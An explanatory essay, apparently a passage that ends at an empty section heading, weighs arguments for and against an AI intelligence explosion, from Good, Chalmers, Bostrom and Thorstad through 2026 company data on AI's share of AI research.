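# Is an intelligence explosion likely? The arguments, the evidence, and the step from possible to probable

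## What is being claimed when an intelligence explosion is called possible, likely or inevitable

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical period in which AI systems become so good at AI research that they help build better systems, which in turn do better research. Researchers call this loop recursive self-improvement. Its hypothesized endpoint is superintelligence, a system that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work. The idea is about sixty years old and for most of that time was developed outside universities. It has entered policy debate because AI companies now use AI systems to build AI systems. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) urged governments to prepare for one. The 22 signatories include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and senior figures at OpenAI and Anthropic.

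The statistician I. J. Good gave the classic statement of the argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest human in all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design still better machines. Good concluded that "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'", which would leave human intelligence far behind.

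In the passage, Good describes a mechanism, then uses the word "unquestionably" to present an explosion as certain, without adding a premise to support that. We can know that a machine is able to design a better one without knowing how much better the next one will be, how long the work will take, or whether each improvement will be harder to find than the last. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) singles out Good's sentence. In the paper's models, an explosion may not follow if ideas get harder to find or if some other input to research runs short.

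Good's certainty is also limited to what would happen *if* someone built the machine. He was more careful about whether someone would, calling it "more probable than not" within the twentieth century. The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge quotes the two sentences side by side in *Technological Singularity* (1993). No one built the machine in that century, so the forecast failed and the conditional claim is still untested.

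### How developers make and measure AI models

Today's AI models are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers. Developers train a model on huge quantities of text and other data, using an automatic procedure that changes the numbers little by little so that the model predicts the data better. In a second stage, called post-training, they train it on tasks, many of them in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer, and the procedure strengthens whatever led to success. Training runs can take three months or more. Running the finished model, for customers or the company's own researchers, is called inference.

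A model's capability depends on computing power (or "compute"), data, and algorithms, which are the methods by which the network learns and runs. New chips and data centres take years to build, whereas a better algorithm can go into use almost at once. By one simple measure from Cunningham and colleagues, algorithmic progress between 2019 and 2026 cut the training needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019, by a factor of 700. Economists call this a rise in algorithmic efficiency, meaning that a given level of capability requires less training computation. Researchers also need computing power to try out new algorithms on test models, and this share is called experimental compute. A software-driven intelligence explosion would come from better algorithms, data and code, without more or better chips. Most of the recent literature concentrates on this kind because its feedback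 loop is the quickest.

The result is harder to measure. The research group Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines a model's results on many benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) into a single score. One point on this index has no meaning by itself. In the figures Cunningham and colleagues use, ten times as much training computation corresponds to roughly 15 more points, so even a steady rise in the index reflects inputs that keep multiplying.

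The other common measure is the time horizon, from the testing organisation METR, which is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours, however long the model itself takes. According to Chan and colleagues, the horizon at first doubled roughly every seven months, and since 2024 it has doubled about every three. Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, likens it to the mean time between failures used in engineering. The underlying tasks are routine professional computer work, and none takes a person longer than 16 hours. Ord observes that even an infinite horizon would only mean perfect reliability on such work, and the model might still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning.

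### Four claims that share a name

The most modest claim is about pace. Chan and colleagues use "intelligence explosion" to mean an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of advances "into months or less". This is the ordinary sense of the term, and any stronger sense should be specified. It does not require the pace to keep rising afterwards or the resulting systems to far exceed human intellect, so four years of progress in four months, followed by a plateau, would qualify.

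Cunningham and colleagues define a different claim, self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI systems can keep speeding up AI progress even if human labour, computing power and other outside inputs stop growing. Their test is an elasticity, the percentage change in an output caused by a one per cent change in an input. Here the input is algorithmic efficiency, *A*, and the output is the speed at which it improves, *Ȧ*. If a one per cent rise in *A* raises *Ȧ* by more than one per cent, counting all the feedback loops, the growth rate rises with *A* and the acceleration sustains itself. If *Ȧ* rises by exactly one per cent, growth stays exponential, and if it rises by less, the growth rate falls. An elasticity above one today can still fall to one or below as some input runs short, in which case the acceleration is only temporary.

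Self-sustaining acceleration and the compression of years of progress into months can each occur without the other. A growth rate that rose from 100% a year to 110% over a decade, with all outside inputs frozen, would meet the economists' test for self-sustaining acceleration but would not squeeze years of progress into months. Conversely, if developers kept multiplying their stock of chips, AI assistance might achieve that compression even though progress would slow again without new hardware. Chan and colleagues make self-sustaining acceleration a necessary condition only for a software-driven intelligence explosion.

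How far the process goes is a separate question from how fast it goes. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) rejects the claim that self-improving agents will quickly become "orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human". He finds its assumptions about growth undersupported. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) describe much the same prospect, in which human-level AI leads fairly rapidly to systems far more capable than humanity as a whole.

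An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so this claim needs a scale on which "ten times as intelligent" means something. Ord illustrates the difficulty with chess programs, which have improved in a roughly straight line on the Elo scale, the standard rating for players. But an Elo rating is the logarithm of a more basic measure of playing strength, and on that measure the programs have improved exponentially. Nobody has settled which scale is the natural one for chess, let alone for intelligence in general. Many of the economic models avoid the problem by tracking efficiency, which determines how many AI researchers a given stock of chips can run. Ord points out that these models therefore describe a labour explosion, in which the researchers multiply without any of them becoming cleverer. He regards this as a lower bound, since the AI workforce could also work on raising its own intelligence.

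In the most extreme case, capability becomes infinite at a finite date, which Ord calls singular growth. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term "intelligence explosion" for this case, while Chan and colleagues use it to mean something very different. Ord is not sure that anyone in the field literally expects singular growth; most take the infinity as a sign that the equations will stop fitting reality some time before that date. Accelerating growth is also not necessarily singular. If capability grew by 10% in one month, 20% in the next, 30% in the one after, and so on for ever, it would eventually outgrow any exponential but still be finite on every date.

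The meaning of "singularity", a word Vinge brought into wide use, has broadened in the same way. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) writes that people use it loosely for technological change too rapid to predict and strictly for speed and intelligence that reach infinity. He uses it for Good's mechanism, whether or not speed and intelligence become infinite.

If an AI company documented a year's worth of progress in five weeks, that would go a long way towards confirming the claim that years of progress could happen in months. It would not show whether the pace would survive a freeze on new chips, or whether the resulting systems outstripped people slightly or vastly. It would be almost no evidence for growth to infinity, because a curve that levels off later can look the same at that stage. Likewise, showing that nothing physical grows without limit would refute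 the claim of infinite growth, but not the first claim.

### From possible to inevitable

Any of these claims can come forward as possible, as likely or as certain, and "possible" alone covers at least three degrees of support.

*An intelligence explosion involves no contradiction.* One coherent model is enough to show this, and the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff supplied one in 1985, which Ord retells. In it, digital researchers double the speed of computers in two years. Because they run on those computers, the next doubling takes one year and the one after that six months, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years. The arithmetic is sound, but whether real chips can behave like this is an empirical question.

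*The laws of physics leave room for an intelligence explosion.* This claim requires showing that the physical limits on computation lie well above the human brain. Chalmers thinks human processing is unlikely to come close to those limits, and if he is right, physics permits systems far beyond us. He also grants that improvement cannot continue indefinitely if energy is finite. This rules out infinite growth, except on unusual measures such as the time horizon, where infinity would only mean that the model never fails.

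To support the claim that *nothing observed so far rules out an intelligence explosion*, researchers have to go through the known obstacles and find that none is known to prevent one. Chan and colleagues do this, and conclude that there is "a coherent pathway" to a software-driven explosion, consistent with the existing evidence. They describe the evidence as mixed on whether a shortage of computing power would stop the process, and acknowledge that they have no direct evidence on whether long training runs would. Consistency with the evidence is weak support, because the same observations may be equally consistent with a speed-up that peters out. They conclude that the possibility deserves serious attention. That judgement rests on the stakes as well as the evidence, so someone who thought an explosion improbable could share it.

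*An intelligence explosion is more likely than not.* This claim needs evidence that an explosion is more probable than all the alternatives combined, including self-improvement that fizzles out, a long plateau below the level of AI an explosion requires, and a decision to stop. Showing that each obstacle might be overcome does not show that all of them probably will be.

To claim that an intelligence explosion is inevitable, one would have to rule out every way it could fail. Vinge moves from possible to inevitable when he writes, "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will." He argues that every advance in automation brings such economic and military advantage that a government which forbids it merely ensures that someone else gets there first. That is a serious argument about prohibition, but prohibition is only one of the ways an explosion could fail to happen. Just before that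 line, Vinge describes another, in which brains turn out to be far more powerful than computers, nobody manages to automate the design of better hardware, and the runaway never begins. His conclusion assumes that no such obstacle exists.

Chalmers makes the more guarded claim that superintelligence will come "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their capacity to create further intelligent systems, including disasters, active prevention and disinclination. Someone could accept his whole argument and still think superintelligence improbable because they think a defeater is likely.

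### Whether, when, and on what condition

Forecasters usually answer "Will it happen?" and "when?" together, so the two questions are easy to confuse. Good's date passed without an ultraintelligent machine, which counts against his timing but is little evidence about his mechanism. Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, and that period has not yet ended. No observation can disprove a forecast that has no date. Chalmers took a middle course, allowing centuries for human-level AI and then decades for each further step. This makes his conclusion easier to defend but also changes it, because a thirty-year climb to superintelligence would satisfy his argument without compressing years of progress into months.

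Conditions do even more work than dates. Many of the calculations in this literature start from the assumption that AI already does all AI research, and ask what would happen next. "Likely once AI can do all AI research" and "likely at all" are different statements, and ordinary probability connects them:

P(explosion) = P(full automation) × P(explosion, given full automation) + P(no full automation) × P(explosion without it)

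Hypothetically, if someone gives full automation by some date a 40% chance, and gives an explosion a 70% chance if that happens, the chance of an explosion by that route is 28%. Any chance that partial automation would be enough to cause an explosion adds to this. A reader who quotes the 70% without its condition more than doubles the 28% estimate.

The condition can itself be ambiguous. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish research that AI *could* do at the same quality and cost as humans from research that AI actually does. Companies might keep employing human researchers for years after AI could replace them, because new technology spreads slowly or because regulators require it.

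An unconditional claim thus assumes that several conditions all hold. AI systems must take over most or all of AI research, and their added effort must more than offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Shortages of computing power or data, and tasks that resist automation, must not stall the process. Each round of improvement must finish quickly enough for the gains to compound within months, and there must be enough room for improvement before the process reaches a limit. For the claims about vastly superhuman minds, greater efficiency must also produce greater general intelligence, and whether it does depends on what intelligence is. The people who own the chips, and the governments with authority over them, must also allow the process to continue.

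## The philosophical argument that machine intelligence would explode, and its critics

Good packed his argument into a few lines. In 2010 Chalmers unpacked it into numbered premises, so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which step fails. He distinguishes three levels of machine. "AI" means a system at least as intelligent as an average human, and "AI+" means one more intelligent than any human. "AI++", or superintelligence, exceeds the most intelligent human by about as much as that human exceeds a mouse. The argument runs:

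1. Before long, there will be AI.
2. Soon after AI exists, there will be AI+.
3. Soon after AI+ exists, there will be AI++.
4. So, before too long, there will be AI++.

Every line of the argument includes the qualification "absent defeaters". The conclusion follows from the premises, but Chalmers supports some of them much better than others.

### Reaching human level and passing it

Chalmers supports the first premise mainly by appealing to brain emulation. He argues that the brain is a machine whose parts obey physical laws, that people will eventually be able to simulate those parts closely, and that a close enough simulation would behave as intelligently as the original. Some philosophers reply that such a simulation might lack consciousness or real understanding. Chalmers sets this objection aside by measuring intelligence purely by behaviour, since a system with superintelligent outputs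 would transform the world whatever went on inside it.

He also argues that because evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, designers with foresight should be able to produce it much faster. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom objected that even if intelligence evolves on only one planet in a trillion, the inhabitants of that planet will observe that it evolved on theirs, so our own existence is weak evidence of how hard intelligence is to produce. The separate evolution of intelligence in octopuses is better evidence because it avoids this selection effect. In his 2012 reply to 26 commentaries on the paper, Chalmers partly conceded the point and gave the evolutionary argument a secondary role.

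The second premise depends on how people first build human-level AI. Chalmers calls a method extendible if people can easily improve it to yield more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction creates human-level intelligence but is not obviously extendible. Brain emulation has the same limitation, because past a certain point, copying a brain more accurately does not make the copy more intelligent. Machine learning is different, because developers can improve the learning procedure or run it for longer. Today's leading models come from machine learning, so developers are taking a route that Chalmers expected to be extendible.

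The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected to this premise on the grounds that no method can be extended without limit. Chalmers answered that a small extension is enough, because the premise only requires getting from human level to somewhat above it. Someone who denied even that would have to believe that humans happen to be at the upper limit, either of intelligence itself or of the intelligence people can build.

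### The proportionality thesis

The third premise is that machines slightly more intelligent than humans will lead to vastly more intelligent ones. Chalmers supports this step with his proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He calls this the "most crucial assumption" in the argument.

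Suppose people can build a machine δ times as intelligent as themselves, where δ is greater than 1. If design ability rises in proportion to intelligence, that machine can build a successor δ times as intelligent as itself, and after *n* rounds intelligence has grown by a factor of δⁿ. At 10% a round, it grows a hundredfold in 49 rounds. In Chalmers's own example of diminishing returns, the gain halves each round, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on. The machines still improve every round, but intelligence never rises more than about 21% above the starting point, so there is no explosion.

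The thesis also sets no timescale. If each of the 49 rounds took a year, the hundredfold rise would take half a century. Chalmers needs a further assumption to show that the rise would be fast, and he suggests that AI+ systems will run on hardware much faster than the brain. His exchange with the economist Robin Hanson showed why speed matters to his conclusion. Hanson thought the conclusion too weak to be interesting, because human intelligence and culture are growing anyway and would eventually reach the same level. Chalmers replied that IQ scores have risen by about three points a decade, which would add 90 points in 300 years, far less than the gap between a human and a mouse.

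To support the thesis, Chalmers's 2010 paper cites Alan Turing, the mathematician who helped to found computer science. Chalmers suggests that Turing's design capacity was only slightly greater than an average person's, yet Turing designed a computer while the average person designed nothing of importance. Thorstad calls this the observational argument and makes two objections. First, it samples a single moment at the very start of computing, when the easy discoveries had yet to be made. Nobody disputes that returns can be high at such a moment, but they may not stay high through many rounds of improvement. Second, the example conflates intelligence with design capacity. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was without being able to design a computer, and it is far from clear that Turing's machines could design anything themselves.

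Both objections succeed. One favourable case from the 1940s cannot support a claim about dozens of future generations, and the thesis requires each machine to pass design ability on to the next, which Turing's computers did not show. Chalmers also defends the thesis by arguing that the space of possible minds is vast, so a designer stuck on one path probably has others, and that an intelligent designer can go straight to a promising region without reaching it through small steps. These are reasons to doubt that improvement stops just above the human level, but they do not establish how much each generation would improve on the last.

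By Chalmers's count, about four of the 26 commentaries endorsed the claim that a singularity is likely, eleven or so were sympathetic, three were mildly sceptical and seven were wholeheartedly sceptical. He thought the success of his argument might depend largely on the proportionality thesis, and he called it a "mild disappointment" that none of the commentaries concentrated on it. McDermott came closest, when he pointed out that a series of ever smaller improvements approaches a limit. Chalmers replied that his definitions exclude such a series, because they require each generation to beat the last by at least a fixed amount. That is correct, but it leaves open whether such generations will exist.

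### Doing without "intelligence", and the defeaters

Chalmers gives a version of the argument that avoids assuming intelligence is a single quantity that could grow by a factor of δ. It replaces intelligence with any capacity that helps its possessor create systems with more of that capacity, such as programming ability. If such a capacity amplifies itself, it will explode, and any abilities correlated with it will rise too. This version depends less on psychology, but it needs a further premise, because an explosion in programming ability matters to the rest of the world only if skill at science, persuasion or war rises too. Chalmers finds such a correlation more plausible for the capacity to do science than for the capacity to be happy, and he treats the extent of these correlations as an open question.

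Chalmers sorts the defeaters into two groups. Situational defeaters include resource shortages and disasters. Motivational defeaters arise when humans or the AI systems themselves are disinclined to pursue an intelligence explosion or actively prevent it. He considers motivational defeaters the most likely to stop the process.

Chalmers counts resource shortages among the defeaters, so his argument covers only the case in which no such shortage occurs. If chips or electricity ran short and self-improvement stalled at a modest level, his conclusion would still be true. This qualification makes the argument hard to refute, but it leaves open whether resources would run short, which is one of the main practical questions about an explosion. Chalmers remarks that most feedback loops in nature stall for lack of something such as energy. He expects energy to last for many generations of AI+, but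 gives no figures.

### Bostrom's formula

The philosopher Nick Bostrom took a different route in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). As Thorstad reports it, he starts from a simple relation:

Rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the design effort applied to improving the system, weighted by the quality of that effort. Recalcitrance is the amount of that effort needed for one more unit of intelligence. The relation is close to a definition, so whether an explosion occurs depends on how the two quantities change as the machine improves.

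Suppose the machine does the design work, with effort proportional to its intelligence, *I*. If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially, perhaps quite slowly. Bostrom goes further and lets recalcitrance fall as 1/*I*, so that improvement gets easier as the machine gets smarter. The growth rate then rises with *I*, which produces singular growth. In his worked case, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, passes a thousand times its starting level by about 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. Those figures fit a model in which the human developers' effort stays constant and the machine initially contributes as much as they do.

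Bostrom uses history to argue that recalcitrance falls as systems improve. He supposes that computer systems doubled in capability every 18 months while the effort spent on them stayed roughly constant. Each unit of improvement would then have taken less effort than the last, with recalcitrance falling as 1/*I*, where *I* is the system's intelligence. Thorstad rejects both suppositions. The 18-month doubling describes hardware, and he argues that intelligence has grown far more slowly than hardware. The effort also increased, because research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014 and the industry kept up the pace only by adding enormous amounts of labour and capital. With those corrections, Bostrom's own formula implies that recalcitrance has been rising.

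Bostrom also describes several ways recalcitrance might be low, three of which Thorstad accepts as plausible routes to improvement. Engineers who had emulated one brain could soon simplify the software or emulate other people. An AI trained on a small body of text could then absorb the Library of Congress. It could also run on more and faster chips. Each would bring rapid gains for a time, but Thorstad sees no reason to expect gains large and lasting enough for superintelligence; humanity, for example, already has the Library of Congress. Bostrom also suggests that one clever software insight might be enough, and that a system with sufficiently general reasoning might apply it to its own design. Thorstad thinks these two suggestions restate the hypothesis without adding evidence.

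He is right that a scenario can be detailed and realistic at every point and still leave its probability unknown. But the same standard applies to the case against an explosion. The history of chip-making shows how hard it was to shrink transistors, which is only indirect evidence about how hard it will be to improve learning algorithms.

In their 2012 chapter, *Why an Intelligence Explosion Is Probable*, the AI researchers Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel considered a machine two to three orders of magnitude above the human level. They argued largely by elimination, taking possible obstacles such as slow experiments, hardware requirements and economic or social resistance, and giving reasons why none of them need stop the process. This is useful against anyone who calls an explosion impossible, but it doesn't show that one is probable. If six independent obstacles each had a 90% chance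 of giving way, the chance that all six would do so is only 53%.

### Thorstad's five reasons for doubt

Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence is a coherent notion and that machines may come near the human level. He gives five reasons to doubt the growth in intelligence that is supposed to follow.

He begins with the burden of proof. He calls sustained, accelerating growth across several orders of magnitude an extraordinary claim, meaning that it starts with a low prior probability. Overcoming that requires strong evidence, and physical possibility or a few suggestive considerations are not enough. A commenter on *Summary*, an online digest of his paper, disputed the starting point, arguing that if the world economy has grown hyperbolically over the long run, further growth of this kind would not be extraordinary. There is evidence for this reply. Ord describes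 the economist Michael Kremer's finding that over the last million years the growth rate of the human population rose roughly in proportion to its size.

Thorstad, however, uses world population as a warning. It grew from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a well-known model published in 1960 extrapolated the curve to an infinite population in 2026. Growth slowed instead, and in 2019 the United Nations projected that the population would level off at around 11 billion by 2100. Population history thus shows that accelerating growth can continue for a very long time but can also end within decades. This makes a low prior for an explosion less obvious than Thorstad suggests, but it doesn't justify a high one.

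His next reason is that good ideas become harder to find, because researchers find the easy ones first. In the United States, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) yielded more than forty approved medicines in the 1950s and less than one by the 2000s. Rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60% between 1971 and 1991, while growth in crop yields fell by 15%. Thorstad adds that the difficulty comes from the problems themselves, so it will remain when machines work on them. That seems right. But as the commenter on *Summary* pointed out, progress can still speed up if the supply of research effort grows faster than the difficulty. AI systems that improve AI systems would increase that supply, and the drug and crop figures don't show which will grow faster in AI research.

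The third reason is bottlenecks. Thorstad takes an example from the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues. If nine-tenths of a process can be sped up without limit and the remaining tenth cannot be sped up at all, the whole process can become at most ten times faster. Factories, mines and power stations may all be bottlenecks of this kind. This is a powerful objection to the claim that machines will become thousands of times more intelligent in a short time, but a much weaker one to the more modest claim that years of progress will fit into months, since a tenfold acceleration would put a year of progress into about five weeks.

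The fourth objection concerns physical constraints. The best transistors are now only about ten times as wide as an atom, chips overheat if too much power runs through them, and a new chip factory costs billions. Thorstad infers that any route to better AI will eventually meet limits like these and slow down. Few advocates would deny this, and Chalmers does not. But growth that ended at a physical limit would still have been an explosion if the limit were high enough. The limits on shrinking transistors also affect only one route to better AI, and are weaker evidence about how much developers could still gain from better software on existing chips.

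### What chess ratings show about growth

Thorstad's last reason is that intelligence grows more slowly than the resources that go into it. He cites a 2022 survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of underground oil reserves. In each field, the computing power used had grown exponentially while performance had improved only linearly. Thorstad also notes that the number of transistors on a leading chip rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had kept pace, computers would have been some 33 million times more intelligent in 2022 than in 1972. He invites anyone who thinks his metrics are misleading to produce others that show consistent exponential growth.

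Ord's point that Elo ratings are logarithmic is an answer to that challenge. A 400-point lead corresponds to odds of ten to one, counting a draw as half a win. If a program gained 100 points a year, its odds against its original self would multiply by about 1.8 every year and reach 100,000 to one after twenty years.

The exponential rise in the odds greatly weakens the evidence from chess and Go. It does not show that intelligence grows exponentially, since weather prediction has no equivalent of the odds of winning. Chalmers anticipated this difficulty, conceding that for any measure of intelligence on which his argument succeeds, there is almost certainly a rescaled one, perhaps logarithmic, on which it fails. He proposed allowing only measures that fit our intuitions about intelligence, but intuition is a poor guide to whether one machine is twice or ten times as clever as another. A better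 approach is to choose a measure that suits the question. A feedback loop depends on how much faster AI research goes when the researcher improves, and neither Elo points nor the odds of winning at chess measure that.

### Whether intelligence can grow apart from its surroundings

Unlike Thorstad, François Chollet, the software engineer who created the Keras programming library, attacked the concept of intelligence itself in his 2017 essay *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*. He argued that intelligence depends on the situation. A brain works as part of a system that includes a body, an environment and a culture, and most of what a person can do comes from tools and knowledge that other people built up over centuries. If so, improving the brain alone would achieve little, because its surroundings would become the limit. Chollet also observed that science is already a self-improving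 system, since it supplies its own tools, and that its progress has been roughly steady despite a huge increase in effort.

Some of Chalmers's commentators had raised similar doubts about understanding, embodiment and culture. Chalmers answered that where such things are essential to intelligence, developers can build them in. They could give an AI a robotic body and place it among other intelligent systems, or simulate its environment along with its brain. That is a good answer to the claim that machines could never be intelligent, but a weaker one to Chollet, whose argument is about the rate of improvement. If an AI must learn from real experiments and from the institutions around it, it can improve only as fast as these allow, and Chollet's objection becomes a version of the bottleneck argument. The objection is then weaker for research on new algorithms, which takes place largely inside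 computers, where most of the AI's surroundings are readily available, than for drug development, which requires trials in patients.

### More researchers instead of cleverer ones

The commenter on *Summary* makes an argument that avoids much of this dispute. If AI research makes each unit of research work cheaper quickly enough, the total amount of effective research could grow hyperbolically, regardless of how intelligent any single machine becomes. Ord calls this a labour explosion, and in practice it might matter almost as much as an intelligence explosion.

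Chalmers made a similar fallback argument in reply to McDermott. A being that could do in one second what the Manhattan Project did with hundreds of geniuses in five years would be many levels beyond us, he argued, even if no individual mind in it exceeded the best human. Muehlhauser and Salamon had also listed easy copying among the advantages of digital minds. This version of the argument does not depend on a scale of intelligence or on the proportionality thesis in its original form.

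The argument does need extra copies of an AI system to be useful. This was debated in the online discussion of *Rebooting the singularity*, a paper by Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought and a co-author. A critic objected that running two AI systems side by side is unlike hiring two researchers, who bring different ideas and training. A company staffed entirely by copies of one engineer would share all her blind spots, and asking a chatbot for research ideas five times does not make the final idea five times as good. Davidson's co-author replied by imagining a talented engineer called Ava, whose copies could retrain and take on separate problems, while a company that keeps hiring from a limited pool has to accept weaker candidates. The critic granted that a few copies of Ava might raise output roughly in proportion, but expected diminishing returns after that. The disagreement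 over larger numbers still matters because a software-driven explosion would involve far more than a few copies.

The paper separates a weak version of the singularity hypothesis from a strong one, and argues that the weak version is nearly as worrying for safety, has better arguments behind it and faces less compelling objections. The hypothesis Thorstad criticizes, by contrast, includes a radical break in human history. In the thread under *Summary*, one reader asked why growth would have to be sustained if a few days of it could leave humans no longer the most intelligent agents in the world. The reply was that acceleration which soon stops gives something like population growth since 1800, which is impressive but hardly a complete break. The reader's point is stronger than the reply when the claim at issue is that years of progress will fit into months.

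Some writers who take the criticism seriously hold a position between the two camps. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* concludes that the most extreme takeoffs are "highly improbable", but that self-improvement could credibly bring rapid changes that matter for safety. Ord, whose chess example helps the advocates, told the podcast host Rob Wiblin (2026) that recursive self-improvement probably won't cause an intelligence explosion.

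### The superteacher

A teacher in the audience at Berkeley once offered Chalmers a parody of Good's argument. In the parody, a superteacher is someone we have taught to surpass every existing teacher. Since teachers can teach other teachers, a superteacher could train still better teachers, who would train better ones again. This would lead to a "teaching explosion", yet people have been teaching teachers for thousands of years without one.

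Chalmers took the parody seriously and looked for where it might fail. We may not know how to train a superteacher. A teacher who is 10% better may not produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching, and the capacity of the human brain probably forces diminishing returns eventually. An advocate of the intelligence explosion can reply that AI design is different because developers can enlarge a model, copy it and rewrite its training procedure, which nobody can do to a pupil.

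These differences make an explosion in AI more plausible than one in teaching, but they are facts about the two activities, and the argument has the same form in both. Without measurements, Good's argument, as Chalmers rebuilt it, gives good reason to think that machines could pass the human level and that no known principle would stop them just beyond it. It doesn't give the gain in each round or the time a round takes, and both are needed to estimate the probability of an intelligence explosion.

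## How much AI already contributes to AI research

Researchers have to measure the gain from each round of improvement because they cannot derive it from the philosophical argument. The first question is whether AI systems can do the work of AI researchers. Most of the figures come from Anthropic and OpenAI, which in 2026 published detailed statistics on how their own staff use AI. Both companies sell the systems they are assessing, and outsiders can check little of the underlying data.

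### Share of code, speed of work and speed of progress

The published figures measure different things, so they can differ widely even for the same project. Suppose a researcher spends 40 hours on a project, 16 of them writing code and 24 deciding what to test, reading results and talking to colleagues. Her experiment then runs for 60 hours on the company's chips, so the project takes 100 hours. If an AI system writes 80% of the code and her coding time falls from 16 hours to 4, her own work takes 28 hours, which makes her about 1.4 times as fast. The experiment still takes 60 hours, so the project takes 88 hours and the research moves only about 1.14 times as fast.

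In practice the gap might be narrower, because she could start a second project while the first experiment runs, or the AI might suggest an experiment that needs less time on the chips. It might also be wider, if checking the AI's code takes up the hours she saved. The effect on overall AI progress would be smaller still, because models also improve through larger training runs, and speeding up a researcher doesn't make those runs larger.

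### How much of the work AI does

The best-known figure comes from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which reports that Claude, the company's family of AI models, wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Merging means adding a change to the company's shared codebase, so the figure leaves out experimental code and throwaway scripts. Anthropic's leaders have put the share at 90% or more with those included. The company considers the 80% figure conservative, because its records miss some of Claude's contributions and because some of the remaining code came from other automatic tools.

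Claude can write a high share of the code without having taken over the same share of what engineers used to do. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024. If Claude wrote 80% of that code, it wrote 6.4 times the 2024 total. Engineers working at their 2024 rate would have written only about 16% of that amount, so the rest is additional. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

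Some of the additional code is useful. In April 2026 Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same. But Anthropic had not thought the job worth four years of anyone's time, so its value to the company was presumably lower than that. The AI safety organisation Redwood Research made a similar point in a 2025 blog post, *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* It guessed that engineers would become less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of the code, because AI makes it easy to generate code of very low value. The post examined a forecast by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who said in March 2025 that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months, and argued that seven months later this had not happened even inside his own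 company. The figures for May 2026 suggest that AI's share of code did rise as Amodei expected, but later than he forecast.

Anthropic has since tried to measure research as well as code. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the company's R&D Automation Index, which runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works with no human involved. At AL3, AI does large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4, where Anthropic says Claude "leads", AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26% in August. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or AL4, and none of it had reached AL5.

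Anthropic built the index from internal records, including Slack messages, and used its own models to make the ratings. A model could mistake a confident report for a finished job, and it may share the blind spots of the model whose work it is rating. As with the share of code, Anthropic could also raise the index simply by starting many more tasks that Claude can handle. The Bloomberg reporter Shirin Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, called the figures the clearest indication yet that AI can help speed up development of future models. The figures are good evidence that Claude does a growing part of the work, but they don't measure how quickly the work gets done.

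OpenAI makes a comparable claim in *Research acceleration* (2026), announcing that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern" by September. It defines this as a system that works under human direction and can complete clearly specified pieces of research, some of which would take a skilled person a few days. OpenAI both set the goal and judged whether it had met it. In its data, a human stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI found that success rates had generally risen between January and July, counting only tasks whose outcome it could establish. The writer Ramez Naam, in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026), interpreted OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat.

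At the start of 2026, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out a task over many steps, using tools such as a code editor) mostly wrote code. By August, researchers were also using them heavily for technical help and for monitoring training runs, and posts to one of the main internal channels for technical support had declined. High-level planning remained a minimal part of the agents' output, which helps to explain why they needed human direction.

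Both companies also count the hours their agents work. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, up from less than one before June. At Anthropic, agent hours overtook human hours in March 2026, and by August the agents that employees direct were working six times as many hours as the employees, according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*. These ratios don't measure how much the workforce has effectively grown, because an hour of agent time may produce nothing of value. Business Today also reports that the agents spend about 80% of their session time waiting for human input.

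OpenAI's use of its chips is stronger evidence. Cunningham and colleagues report that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally grew a hundredfold in the six months to July 2026. A chip running a coding agent cannot run an experiment at the same time, so OpenAI is giving up experiments it values in exchange for the agents' work. However, the share probably started very small, and OpenAI could be overestimating the value of that work.

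### How much faster researchers work

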